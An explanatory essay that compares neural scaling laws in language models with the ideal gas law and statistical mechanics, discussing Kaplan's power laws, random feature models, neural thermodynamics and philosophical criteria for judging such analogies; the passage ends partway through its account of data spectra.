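# Explaining neural scaling laws from microscopic models of data and features: the analogy with statistical mechanics

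## Gas laws, their microscopic explanation, and neural scaling laws

Neural scaling laws are empirical regularities in how neural networks improve with size and training data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which training tunes until the function's outputs fit example data. The usual measure of success is the test loss, the network's average error on data not used in training. When researchers train larger networks or use more data, the test loss falls roughly as a power of the quantity they increase. The pattern holds across many orders of magnitude and involves only a few aggregate numbers, although the largest networks contain hundreds of billions of parameters.

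A litre of air at the freezing point of water contains about 2.7 × 10^22 molecules, but its pressure, volume and temperature satisfy one short equation. Statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the bulk behaviour of matter from the statistics of its parts, explains why. Some theorists hope to explain neural scaling laws the same way. They start with a microscopic model, a simplified description of the many components of a dataset or network, and derive from it a macroscopic law, a relation among a few aggregate quantities such as loss and data size.

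### From molecules to the gas law

Robert Boyle published in 1662 the finding that the pressure of a confined gas, multiplied by its volume, stays constant as long as the temperature does. Later experimenters worked out how the product depends on temperature and on the amount of gas, and in 1834 Émile Clapeyron combined their results into the ideal gas law. In modern notation it reads

pV = nkT

where p is the pressure, V the volume, n the number of molecules, T the absolute temperature and k Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The experiments behind it required no opinion about what a gas consists of.

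Daniel Bernoulli gave an early, partial explanation of the gas laws in 1738. The modern textbook version, as in Physics LibreTexts' *Pressure, Temperature, and RMS Speed*, assumes a very large number of identical molecules of mass m in a rigid box. The molecules move equally in all directions, take up almost none of the box's volume, lose no energy when they collide, and exert no forces except in collisions.

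Take one molecule whose velocity towards a particular wall is v_x. When it bounces, its momentum in that direction reverses from m·v_x to −m·v_x, a change of 2m·v_x. If the box has length ℓ, the molecule comes back to the same wall after a round trip of 2ℓ, which takes a time 2ℓ/v_x. The average force it exerts is the momentum change divided by that time, m·v_x²/ℓ. Adding up all n molecules gives a total force of n·m⟨v_x²⟩/ℓ, where the angle brackets denote an average over molecules. Since no direction is special, v_x² accounts on average for a third of the full squared speed v². Dividing the force by the area of the wall turns it into a pressure, and the result is

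pV = (1/3) n m ⟨v²⟩

This calculation leaves out collisions between molecules. Including them would not change the result, because molecules with random velocities still have random velocities after they collide.

For one mole of gas (6.02 × 10^23 molecules) at 273 K, nkT is about 2,270 joules. Dividing this by a volume of 22.4 litres (0.0224 cubic metres) gives a predicted pressure of about 101 kilopascals, which is ordinary atmospheric pressure at sea level.

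Gas pressure is steady, even though molecules strike the wall at random, because random variations in a large sum are small relative to its mean. If a quantity is the sum of n independent contributions of similar size, its mean grows in proportion to n, but its typical deviation from the mean grows only as √n, because deviations in opposite directions partly cancel. The relative fluctuation is therefore about 1/√n, which is 10 per cent for a hundred molecules, 0.1 per cent for a million and roughly one part in 10^12 for a mole. Physics LibreTexts compares the gas to a casino, whose takings vary from hour to hour but over a year come very close to what the odds imply. HyperPhysics' *Kinetic Theory* likewise notes that statistics gives precise and dependable results for a gas as a whole, although its individual molecules are unpredictable. The relative fluctuations vanish only for infinitely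 many particles, an idealisation that physicists call the thermodynamic limit. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites this limit as a precedent for studying neural networks in the limit of infinite size.

Statistical mechanics also provides a way to derive the gas law from entropy, without tracking molecules' collisions with the walls. The entropy S of a gas is k times the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements compatible with its macroscopic state. If the molecules don't interact, the number of possible positions for each is proportional to V, so the number of arrangements of all n molecules is proportional to V^n, and S equals nk·log V plus terms that don't depend on V. Course notes from the University of Illinois then use the general thermodynamic relation that p/T is the rate at which entropy grows with volume. That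 rate is nk/V, which gives the gas law, pV = nkT. The derivation depends on the number of molecules and their independence, but not on their mass or speed. The same method works for any system whose entropy can be computed, and it yields different laws for different systems.

### What the derivation added

Experimenters could measure temperature with a thermometer long before they knew what it measured. Setting the molecular result beside the experimental law gives an answer:

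(1/2) m ⟨v²⟩ = (3/2) kT

Absolute temperature is proportional to the mean kinetic energy of a molecule. Helium and xenon atoms at the same temperature have the same mean kinetic energy, although a xenon atom is more than thirty times heavier. Boltzmann's constant, which is just a fitted number in the gas law alone, now has a physical meaning: it converts between temperature and energy, and its value is the same for every gas.

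The textbook site physics.info argues that the equation is more than a definition of temperature, because it joins assumptions about invisible molecules to Newton's laws and to gas laws that rested on separate observations. The site concludes that the assumptions must be true, but a different picture of matter might have produced the same law. Better evidence came from predictions of quantities that do not appear in the gas law. A gas of single atoms has a total energy of (3/2)nkT, so warming one mole of it by one kelvin at constant volume should take 12.5 joules. Nitrogen molecules at 20 °C should have a root-mean-square speed of 511 metres per second, which is plausible given that sound travels through air at about 340 metres per second. Even so, many physicists at the start of the twentieth century still regarded atoms as hypothetical. Opinion turned after Albert Einstein (1905) and Marian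 Smoluchowski (1906) used the kinetic theory to make accurate quantitative predictions about Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles suspended in a fluid.

The derivation also shows where the law should fail, because each assumption marks a boundary. Real molecules take up room and attract one another. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals put both facts into a corrected equation, which for one mole reads

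(p + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

Here R is Boltzmann's constant multiplied by the number of molecules in a mole, b is the volume that the molecules themselves exclude, and a measures their attraction. For nitrogen, b is about 0.039 litres. This is less than 0.2 per cent of a volume of 22.4 litres, so the ideal law is very accurate there. If the gas is compressed a hundredfold, b rises to 17 per cent of the volume. According to the Illinois notes, the approximation usually improves as the density falls and the atoms move further apart. Boyle's measurements alone could have shown that the law breaks down at high pressure, but not why, or which property of a gas predicts the size of the error.

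### Universality

Universality means that systems with different components can obey the same macroscopic law with the same exponents. The ideal gas is a simple example. Helium and nitrogen obey the same equation when dilute because their particles hardly interact, so the differences between their particles have little effect. Universality is surprising when the particles interact strongly.

When a liquid and its vapour are heated in a sealed vessel, the liquid grows less dense and the vapour denser, until their densities become equal at the critical point. For ethane this happens at 32 °C and 48.7 bar. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference in density shrinks as (T_c − T)^β, where the critical exponent β is about 0.33. A magnet whose atoms can point only up or down along one axis also has a critical temperature, at which it loses its magnetisation. Just below it, the magnetisation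 shrinks as (T_c − T)^β with the same exponent, although the critical temperatures of the two systems can differ by hundreds of degrees and the constants in front of the power differ too.

Physicists believe that such exponents depend only on a few broad features of a system, such as the number of dimensions of space, the range of the forces and the number of directions in which the atoms can point. For example, a magnet whose atoms can point in any direction has a slightly different exponent, about 0.37. Experiments and exactly solvable models support this view, but there is no general proof. The standard explanation uses the renormalization group, a technique for describing a system at coarser and coarser scales. As Simon and colleagues put it, most details "wash out" in the process and only a handful of aggregate effects remain.

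A microscopic model can correctly predict a power law but give the wrong exponent for it. The van der Waals equation, for example, has a critical point near which the difference in density follows a power law, but with β equal to 1/2. This exponent is wrong because the equation treats every molecule as if it were subject to the average attraction of all the others, and so neglects the correlated fluctuations that dominate near a critical point.

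### Power laws in the loss of language models

The comparison with neural networks starts from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Earlier researchers had seen power laws in the error of learning systems, but Kaplan and colleagues measured them over a far wider range for Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Their networks had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Their datasets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

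The networks learned to predict the next token of a text. Their test loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, averaged over the test text. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 per cent for the correct token, and a loss of 2 nats to about 14 per cent.

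Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens of training data. With ample data, the measured loss followed

L(N) = (N_c/N)^α_N, with α_N about 0.076,

and with a large enough network it followed

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α_D, with α_D about 0.095.

N_c and D_c are fitted constants. The powers α_N and α_D are the scaling exponents, and a larger exponent means faster improvement.

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^-0.076, or about 0.95, whether the network has a million parameters or a billion. Taking logarithms of the first formula gives log L = α_N·log N_c − α_N·log N, so a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes shows the power law as a straight line whose downward slope is the exponent α_N. An exponential decline would curve downwards more and more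 steeply on the same chart.

Because these exponents are small, even large increases in scale reduce the loss only modestly. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters if only the network grew, or about 1,500 times as many tokens if only the dataset grew. The law implies that increasing N a millionfold reduces the loss by a factor of just under three.

Much of the interest of the result lay in what made no difference. At a fixed number of parameters, the shape of the network mattered very little: a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. On other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, the loss was somewhat higher but fell with nearly the same exponent. There were limits to this indifference. An older type of network, the LSTM, kept up with Transformers on tokens early in a passage and fell behind on later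 ones. The law was also clean only for a suitable count of parameters, one that left out the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into numbers. With the embeddings included, the number of layers seemed to matter as well. (The gas law has a comparable requirement: pressure is proportional to temperature only if the temperature counts from absolute zero.)

### The joint formula and its plateaus

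The separate laws for N and D apply when the other resource is plentiful. For the general case Kaplan and colleagues proposed a single formula:

L(N,D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

They had three reasons for this form. First, changing how text is split into tokens should only rescale the loss. Second, the formula should reduce to the law for N when data are unlimited, and to the law for D when the network is unlimited. Third, when the dataset is very large, the effect of its finite size should shrink in proportion to 1/D, because the variance of an average over D samples does. The pressure of a gas is steady for the same statistical reason. They described the third reason as more speculative than the others and relied mainly on the quality of the fit, which was excellent except for the smallest datasets, of about 20 million tokens.

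When N grows while D stays fixed, the term containing N is at first much larger than D_c/D, the other term inside the brackets, and the loss falls as N^-α_N. This is the power-law region. As N grows further, its term shrinks until D_c/D is nearly all that remains, and the loss reaches a plateau at (D_c/D)^α_D because D has become the bottleneck. The same happens when D grows and N stays fixed. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, take the power law and the plateau together as the phenomenon that a theory has to reproduce.

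Kaplan and colleagues fitted the joint formula with α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13, which indicate the sizes involved. The last two rows extrapolate beyond the networks they trained.

| Parameters N | Loss with unlimited data (nats) | Loss with 1 billion tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.29 | 3.34 |
| 100 million | 2.76 | 2.96 |
| 1 billion | 2.32 | 2.79 |
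| 10 billion | 1.95 | 2.75 |
| 100 billion | 1.63 | 2.75 |

With a billion tokens, the two terms in the brackets are equal at about 110 million parameters, and beyond a billion parameters further growth barely lowers the loss. A developer can avoid this plateau by enlarging the network and the dataset together. Keeping the two terms in proportion requires D to grow as N^(α_N/α_D), or N^0.74, so a network eight times larger needs roughly five times the data. These numbers are open to dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that different fits exist, and Maloney and colleagues point to a later study that found α_N and α_D equal.

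The formula is also limited because it allows the loss to approach zero as N and D both grow without bound. Real text is never perfectly predictable, so the loss must level off somewhere above zero. More of the scarce resource would remove a plateau but not this floor. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the floor in their data. However, they found that their laws for computing power and for data, when extrapolated, contradict each other at around 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws must break down by that point.

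### The origin of the analogy

In the discussion at the end of their paper, Kaplan and colleagues suggest that their scaling relations might be counterparts of the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature in the same way for every gas, regardless of most details of its molecules. The comparison is natural because loss depends only weakly on a network's depth and width. They also want a theory from which the scaling relations would follow, "a 'statistical mechanics' underlying the 'thermodynamics' we have observed". They hope that it would give more precise predictions and a systematic understanding of where the laws stop holding, as the molecular derivation did for the gas laws.

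At that point the researchers had the counterpart of Boyle's law but no microscopic explanation for it. They began an appendix on caveats by admitting that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of the laws, and they called the dependence on model size and computing power especially mysterious. They also did not know which of their results came from the structure of human language and which were universal. Within months OpenAI had nonetheless built GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times the size of the largest model in the scaling study, as *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* recounts.

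Maloney and colleagues explicitly present their solvable model as a microscopic framework from which the observed behaviour follows, just as thermodynamics follows from statistical mechanics. But Simon and colleagues, writing in April 2026, state that nobody yet knows why the loss falls as a power law or what sets the exponent. They compare scaling laws to the laws of Boyle, Kepler and Ohm, which experiments established before anyone could explain them. They list several candidate explanations and judge that none can reliably predict the observed exponents in advance across realistic settings.

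### Spectra, features and random feature models

Most of the candidate explanations summarise a dataset by the spectrum of its covariance matrix. Each example in the dataset is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 3,072. The covariance matrix records, for every pair of positions in the list, how strongly the two numbers vary together across examples. Its eigenvectors are the independent directions in which the data vary, and each eigenvalue is the amount of variation in the corresponding direction. The spectrum is the set of eigenvalues in decreasing order.

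Neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together. If two such pixels each have a brightness variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 1.9, for the direction in which both brighten, and 0.1, for the direction in which one brightens as the other darkens. Their average brightness therefore captures 95 per cent of the total variance. In the same way, the spectrum of a full dataset shows how much more variance a model could capture with each additional direction.

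A feature is a quantity that a model computes from the input and uses to make its prediction. In an image classifier, a feature might be the strength of a vertical edge at a particular location. In an ordinary neural network, each layer computes features from those of the previous layer. Training adjusts all the layers, so the features change during training. This change is called feature learning, and it makes real networks hard to analyze mathematically.

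A random feature model removes the difficulty by keeping the features fixed. It forms N combinations of the input numbers, using random weights that are drawn once and never changed, and passes each combination through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The N results are its features. The prediction is a weighted sum of them, and training adjusts only the weights in that sum. Finding the best weights is then a linear regression problem, which has an exact solution. Theorists can average that solution over all the random draws using the mathematics of large random matrices, whose aggregate properties become predictable as the matrices grow, much as the pressure of a gas becomes predictable as the number of molecules grows. In these models N is also the number of trained weights, whereas in the measurements of Kaplan and colleagues it is the number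 of all the network's parameters except the embeddings.

One known drawback of the simplification, observed by Simon and colleagues, is that models linear in their trained parameters often overestimate how much data a real network needs, because a real network can adapt its features to the task.

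## What the analogy claims and what would make it a good one

Random feature models are unrealistic models of neural networks because they cannot learn features. Theorists who use them to explain language models defend the choice by analogy with physics. The molecules in the textbook model of a gas are also unrealistic, but the gas law derived from them describes real air well. How well this analogy supports the use of random feature models depends on which parts of a neural network correspond to which parts of a gas, and on how much a simplified model has to get right before it explains anything.

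### The argument from physics

Maloney and colleagues ask which properties of datasets produce scaling laws, which models show these laws, by what mechanism, and whether the laws can break down. They look for a statistical property that natural datasets share, build the simplest model of data and features that has it, solve the model for large N and D, and compare the resulting loss curve with the measured one. They call the model minimal because simpler versions, which they solve in an appendix, reproduce only part of the curve. They consider one of the main benefits of a solved model to be that it also covers conditions no experiment has reached.

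They derive the observed pattern only "in a class of large-parameter and big-data models", and they warn that results for models linear in their trained parameters may not carry over to networks that learn features.

Roberts had already made the general case in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook he co-wrote. It quotes the engineer Sadi Carnot's 1824 complaint that people barely understood the theory of steam engines and improved them almost by chance, and jokingly applies it to deep learning. The lesson the book takes from statistical mechanics is that a system becomes simpler to describe theoretically when it has very many elementary parts.

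The same book notes one difference: nineteenth-century physicists knew the macroscopic laws and had to guess at the atoms, whereas deep learning researchers already know every operation a network performs. The open question is why training produces one function rather than another.

Simon and colleagues observe that researchers can record every weight and gradient of a network, whereas the distributions that training data come from "have defied simple characterization". Since the weights are already known to exist, the microscopic hypothesis that a successful model of scaling laws would support is about the data.

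### Learning mechanics

Simon and his thirteen co-authors predict a general theory of training, which would explain more than scaling laws. They call it learning mechanics. Mechanics describes how forces move objects through space, and training moves a network's parameters through the space of their possible values. The gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest, corresponds to the force. A network settles near a minimum of the loss, much as a physical system settles where its potential energy is lowest.

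They back the comparison with five kinds of existing research, each with a counterpart in physics. Solvable toy networks correspond to the hydrogen atom, and limits of infinite width or depth to the thermodynamic limit. Scaling laws correspond to the laws of Boyle and Ohm. Studies of training settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) resemble the use of the Reynolds number to tell whether a fluid will flow smoothly or turbulently without solving for the flow. The tendency of different networks to learn similar things corresponds to critical phenomena.

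They also draw seven desiderata for the theory from the mature branches of physics. It should be fundamental, starting from a description of training and eventually explaining any assumption it adopts along the way. It should be mathematical, and predictive enough that simple, repeatable measurements can check it. It should be comprehensive, covering the training process, the internal features and the final weights in one picture, though at a coarse resolution. It should be intuitive, and it should be useful, for instance by reducing trial and error in training and giving work on AI safety a rigorous basis. Finally, it should be humble, meaning explicit about where it stops applying.

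No existing theory meets this specification. The requirement that a theory be fundamental is especially hard for models of scaling laws to meet, because most of them assume some statistical structure in the data without deriving it. Simon and colleagues allow such assumptions as interim tools. They also answer several general objections to the project, which belong with the case against the analogy.

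### The map, part by part

The table shows the correspondence for the model of Maloney and colleagues. The latent dimension M is the number of independent components that the model of data uses to generate each example.

| Gas | Model of scaling laws | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules | Components of the data, and features computed from them | Loose |
| Newton's laws of motion | The formula for the best-fitting weights | Loose |
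| Average over molecular motions | Average over random datasets, tasks and feature weights | Loose |
| Infinitely many molecules at fixed density | Infinite N, D and M at fixed ratios | Exact as mathematics |
| pV = nkT | L(N,D) | Loose |
| Molecular volume, which limits the gas law | M, which limits the scaling law | Loose |
| Temperature, entropy, thermal equilibrium | None | Empty |

The molecules of a single gas are identical, but the components of a dataset differ greatly in variance. In one simulation by Maloney and colleagues, a component's variance is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, so the thousandth component has a millionth of the variance of the first. When they gave every component the same variance, the power law in the loss disappeared. The model's scaling law therefore depends on a particular pattern of differences between components, whereas a gas law holds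 because the differences between molecules don't matter.

The averages also differ in kind. A single reading of a pressure gauge averages over an enormous number of molecular collisions. A developer trains one network on one dataset, while the theory averages over datasets that nobody will collect. Physicists face the same situation in materials with impurities frozen in random places, and call it quenched disorder. The average is informative only if a single random draw nearly always gives a result close to it. This held well in the simulations, where individual runs scattered noticeably only when N or D was about ten or less.

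The analogy is closest in the limit of large systems. Maloney and colleagues can compute the average loss when N, D and M are all large, whatever the ratios between them, but not for arbitrary values. The errors shrink as inverse powers of the three numbers. It matters that all three grow together, because a network with infinitely many parameters can fit a fixed dataset perfectly, and Simon and colleagues note that the loss no longer scales with model size in this limit.

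Even so, the two theories use the limit for opposite purposes. If the number of molecules and the volume of a gas both double at constant temperature, the pressure stays the same. Size drops out, which is why one law serves for a balloon and a gasworks. For an optimally tuned version of their model, Maloney and colleagues fit the loss with

L(N,D) = L_0 (1/N + 1/D)^α

where L_0 is a constant and α is the scaling exponent for both resources. If N and D both double here, the loss falls by a factor of 2^α. Size is the whole subject.

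Simon and colleagues sharpen the contrast with their Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that a finite network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one, as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. If they are right, the scaling law for N describes how fast the error from finite size shrinks, and the thermodynamic limit discards this kind of correction. A closer analogy in physics is a magnet at its critical temperature, where the magnetisation of a finite sample shrinks as a power of the sample's size.

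The scaling law resembles the gas law in that both relate a few aggregate quantities and leave out nearly everything else. But the gas law has one constant for all gases and no adjustable exponent, whereas the scaling exponent α depends on the dataset. Maloney and colleagues list "a lack of universality" among their main results. In their model, only data with a power-law spectrum produce scaling laws, and the slope of the spectrum determines α. The latent dimension M is similar to the molecular volume b in van der Waals's equation because each sets the scale at which the simple law stops working, but unlike b, M has no known value for any real dataset.

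The last row of the table is empty because the model does not include training. A formula gives the best weights directly, as though training had run forever without noise, so nothing fluctuates at a temperature or maximises an entropy. For the same reason, the model does not explain the third scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues measured, the one for computing power.

### Borrowed mathematics

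Physicists were calculating how learning machines behave long before anyone measured a scaling law for language models, and that older work uses physics differently. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a field called the statistical mechanics of learning, which has grown for about four decades. Its researchers study networks using methods developed for systems with very many interacting parts.

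Elizabeth Gardner published one of the founding calculations in 1988. For a perceptron, a network with a single layer of N weights that sorts inputs into two classes, she calculated the fraction of all possible weight settings that classify D random examples correctly. This resembles counting the arrangements of a gas that are compatible with its energy. The fraction shrinks as D grows, and for large N it vanishes at D = 2N, beyond which the perceptron cannot classify all the examples correctly.

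In 1992, Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby treated the error E on the training examples as an energy. They assumed that the probability of noisy training producing a particular set of weights is proportional to exp(−E/T). Physicists use the same formula for a body at temperature T, but here T measures the noise in training. Averaging over weights and random examples then gives the test error as a function of the ratio D/N. For networks that respond smoothly to changes in their weights, the test error eventually falls as an inverse power of D. In some networks whose weights can take only discrete values, it drops suddenly to zero.

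A solvable model produced a power law in the amount of data decades ago. In the best-known cases, however, the exponent is 1, roughly ten times the one Kaplan and colleagues measured for language. Most of these calculations assumed unstructured random inputs, and more recent models differ mainly in giving the data structure.

Maloney and colleagues use Feynman diagrams, a technique from particle physics, to keep track of the terms in their averages. In the limit of large N and D, only diagrams that can be drawn without crossing lines contribute. Other theorists had calculated closely related averages with the replica method, which comes from the physics of disordered magnets, or with long proofs from probability theory. The answers agree where the calculations overlap. The central quantity goes back to Marchenko and Pastur's original work on random matrices.

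That agreement is good evidence that the answers are correct, but not that networks resemble matter, because the same results follow with or without tools from physics. Banks price options with a version of the heat equation, but that doesn't mean options have a temperature. A paper full of partition functions and replicas may contain no explanatory claim about scaling laws, and a good explanation might use no physics.

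### Thermodynamics taken literally

Some researchers go further and identify quantities in training that behave like temperature or entropy. *Towards a theory of machine learning* (2020) constructs statistical ensembles and a partition function for neural networks, and arrives at a "second law of learning". The most developed version for language models is *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

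They start from earlier findings that the loss of a language model, plotted over its parameters, resembles a river at the bottom of a steep valley. Training drifts slowly downstream while it bounces quickly between the valley walls. Their toy version has two parameters:

ℓ(x,y) = c(y) + (1/2) a(y) x²

Here y is the position along the river, x the distance from the riverbed, c(y) the height of the riverbed and a(y) the steepness of the walls. Each training step estimates the gradient from a small sample of the data, so the estimate is noisy. Write η for the learning rate and σ_g for the size of the noise. A step multiplies x by (1 − ηa) and adds random noise of size ησ_g. Once x has settled into a steady spread, its variance σ² is the same before and after a step:

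σ² = (1 − ηa)² σ² + η² σ_g²

When ηa is small, this gives σ² = ησ_g²/(2a). The average extra loss from bouncing across the valley is then (1/2)aσ² = ησ_g²/4, which doesn't depend on the steepness a.

In physics, the equipartition theorem gives each vibrating part of a body at temperature T an average potential energy of (1/2)kT, however stiff its spring. Steepness corresponds to stiffness, so the learning rate η corresponds to temperature. Liu and colleagues call the extra loss thermal, and they call its rate of change with η the heat capacity.

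They tested the linear relation on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, by varying the learning rate η at the end of training. Over most of the range, the final loss followed 3.145 + 110η. At a learning rate of 0.0006, which they used for most of the run, the thermal part is about 0.07, or 2 per cent of the loss. From the slope, they estimated that about 5 million directions in parameter space, 4 per cent of the total, are steep valley directions and the rest are river directions. The relation failed at very low final rates. The loss was lowest at a rate of about 0.00005 instead of at zero, which they attribute to cooling too fast for x to stay in equilibrium.

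The toy model also predicts that the best way to lower the learning rate is to halve it at once and then reduce it roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps since the reduction began. In a simulation with 10,000 equally steep directions, the predicted settings gave the lowest loss. When the steepness varied between directions, the less steep ones took much longer to settle.

Other entries in the dictionary are weaker. The first law of thermodynamics corresponds to splitting the loss into a river part and a valley part, but Liu and colleagues concede that this correspondence is not yet quantitative. A wider valley has more entropy, which should push a noisy optimiser towards flatter regions, but in GPT-2 they found only a slight effect, early in training.

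They assume that the river is straight and that the noisy updates use no momentum (a running average of past gradients that most practical methods include), and their derivation of the best schedule treats all directions as equally steep. A single temperature would describe the network only if the noise were also equal in all directions, because the thermal loss in a direction depends on σ_g as well as on η.

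This is real physics-style theory that leads to a measured number, but it explains how one network's loss depends on its learning rate rather than explaining neural scaling laws. It leaves open how far the riverbed c(y) eventually descends and how that depends on N and D. Accepting or rejecting the whole thermodynamic dictionary therefore neither supports nor undermines the spectral account of scaling laws.

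### Analogy, reduction and irrelevant detail

Several ideas from the philosophy of science help to judge the explanatory claim. In 1966, Mary Hesse laid out analogies as a table with two columns, one for the familiar system and one for the unfamiliar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates her scheme with a 1785 argument by the philosopher Thomas Reid that the other planets may be inhabited because they orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does. Hesse called the similarities between columns horizontal relations. Her vertical relations hold within a column, for example between having a moon and supporting life. Reid had many horizontal similarities but no reason to think that orbits and moons have much to do with life.

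It is also a mistake to attribute the form of scaling laws to the size of networks. Networks and gases both have billions of parts and follow simple laws, but in a gas the large number of molecules explains only why the pressure is steady. The form of the law comes from how the molecules move and from their independence. In the model of Maloney and colleagues, large numbers likewise make the loss predictable, but large numbers alone would allow a smooth curve of any shape. The power-law form comes from the spectrum of the data.

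Hesse also sorted the points of comparison into positive analogy (known similarities), negative analogy (known differences) and neutral analogy (unsettled points), terms that the encyclopedia traces to John Maynard Keynes. For scaling laws, the positive part includes the small number of aggregate variables and the usefulness of infinite limits. The negative part includes the unequal components, the missing temperature and the dependence on size. Whether scaling exponents fall into universality classes, as critical exponents do, is still neutral. The neutral part is the most useful part of an analogy because it suggests what to investigate.

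An analogy can also mislead. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms that emit light to tuning forks, and searched the spectral lines for the patterns of a vibrating string or fork. The correct explanation turned out to be quantum mechanical. According to the encyclopedia, an analogy can make a hypothesis plausible enough to pursue. Whether the resulting model is good depends on how well it accounts for the data.

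The standard starting point for that second job is Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961), which takes the derivation of the gas laws from molecular theory as a leading example. Nagel held that one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's. If the older theory uses a word that the newer one lacks, an extra assumption must connect that word to the newer theory's terms. Newton's mechanics has no term for temperature, so the derivation needs an assumption linking temperature to mean kinetic energy. Nagel saw that anyone can invent premises from which a given law follows, so he also required independent evidence for the premises.

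Models of scaling laws also need links between their own quantities and the ones measured in experiments. Maloney and colleagues count features, while Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, and a simple random feature network has far more parameters than features. Maloney and colleagues connect the two counts using the mathematical result that a very wide network, trained in the regime where its features barely change, behaves as a linear model with one feature for every parameter. Outside that regime the link is less secure.

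Nagel's picture suits a theory whose premises are roughly true. A random feature model is plainly false of a Transformer, but Robert Batterman and Collin Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, defend the use of such models. They argue that a very simplified model explains a pattern when there is an account of why the details that distinguish the real systems make no difference to it. In their view, the model does not explain the pattern by resembling those systems. The renormalization group supplies such an account for fluids and magnets. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* turns the idea into a rule that modellers may use an idealised model to explain a system if the two belong to the same universality class.

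Critics reply that the explanation still comes from what the model and its targets have in common. This dispute matters less for scaling laws than it might, because both sides ask for more than a matching curve. Maloney and colleagues reason that feature learning is probably inessential, since their model has none and still shows the power law and the plateau. Their result establishes that a curve of this shape can arise without feature learning, but not that Transformers produce the curve in the same way or that feature learning doesn't change the exponent.

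### Four tests

These ideas lead to four questions to put to any microscopic model of scaling laws.

A good analogy would derive the form of the scaling law from assumptions that can be stated and checked separately, which is Nagel's demand for independent evidence. The joint formula of Kaplan and colleagues fails this test because they chose it to have the right limits and then fitted it. Models that assume a power law in the data are harder to judge. Maloney and colleagues summarize their result as "power-law in, power-law out". The assumption can be checked independently, by measuring a dataset's spectrum before training a network on it, so the derivation has content. But it leaves the power law in the data unexplained, and a model that derived the scaling law from something other than a power law would explain more.

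The model should also derive the exponent from a quantity measured in advance. Simon and colleagues call this the decisive test of any theory of scaling laws, and note that the measured exponents don't look like the simple fractions that elementary arguments about dimensions tend to produce. Many mechanisms yield a power law, so we can't tell them apart by the form alone. Van der Waals's equation, for example, would pass a test of form even though its critical exponent is wrong.

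The standard has to be strict because, when an exponent is small, a slight error in it greatly changes the predicted number of parameters. If α_N were 0.086 instead of 0.076, halving the loss would take about 3,200 times as many parameters, not 9,000. A prediction off by 0.01 would look excellent on a chart but still mislead anyone planning a large training run.

A good model should also predict when and at what scale the law fails. Kinetic theory does this through the volume and attraction of molecules, and Simon and colleagues ask for the same thing when they call for humility. Failure here means that the joint formula stops fitting altogether. A plateau doesn't count, although some papers call it a "breakdown", because it is part of the law that the model has to reproduce. The model of Maloney and colleagues predicts failure when N or D approaches M, but this will be hard to test until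 someone finds a way to measure M for text or images.

Finally, the result should hold when the details change. A theorist can replace one nonlinear function with another, drop the assumption that the data follow a bell curve, or let the features learn, and see whether the form and exponent of the scaling law stay the same. This is the practical version of what Batterman and Rice ask for, and it is the only one of the four criteria that bears directly on whether a toy model is relevant to a Transformer. Maloney and colleagues have a modest result of this sort, in which the spectrum need only approximate a power law, whatever process generated it.

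A robust result should not depend on the details of the data or the network, but a correct exponent must depend on some of them, because exponents differ between datasets. If every detail mattered, no simplified model could predict the exponent. Simplified models work for critical points in physics because only a few properties of a system determine its exponents. A microscopic theory of neural scaling needs a similarly short list of properties, and the rival models differ mainly over which ones belong on it.

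## The view that scaling laws come from the spectrum of the data

On the spectral view, the property of the data that matters most is how quickly the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix fall. Natural datasets have a few strong directions of variation and a very long tail of weak ones. A larger network trained on more data captures more of the tail, and the loss comes from what it still misses. Maloney and colleagues turned this idea into a solvable model. Later theorists proved some of the missing steps and added training time as a variable.

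### The short argument

Suppose that the data have independent components, numbered from the strongest to the weakest, and that component i has variance i^-(1+α) for some positive α. Suppose also that the quantity to predict depends on all of them. A model with N features can represent at most N independent components, and D examples carry information about at most D. The model can therefore learn roughly n = min(N, D) components. At best these are the n strongest, and the remaining error comes from the variance of all the others:

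Σ_(i>n) i^-(1+α) ≈ ∫_n^∞ x^-(1+α) dx = n^-α/α

Summing the tail of a power law lowers its exponent by one, so theorists write the exponent of the spectrum as 1 + α to leave α for the sum. With α = 0.5, the components after the first 100 sum to 0.2, and those after the first 10,000 sum to 0.02.

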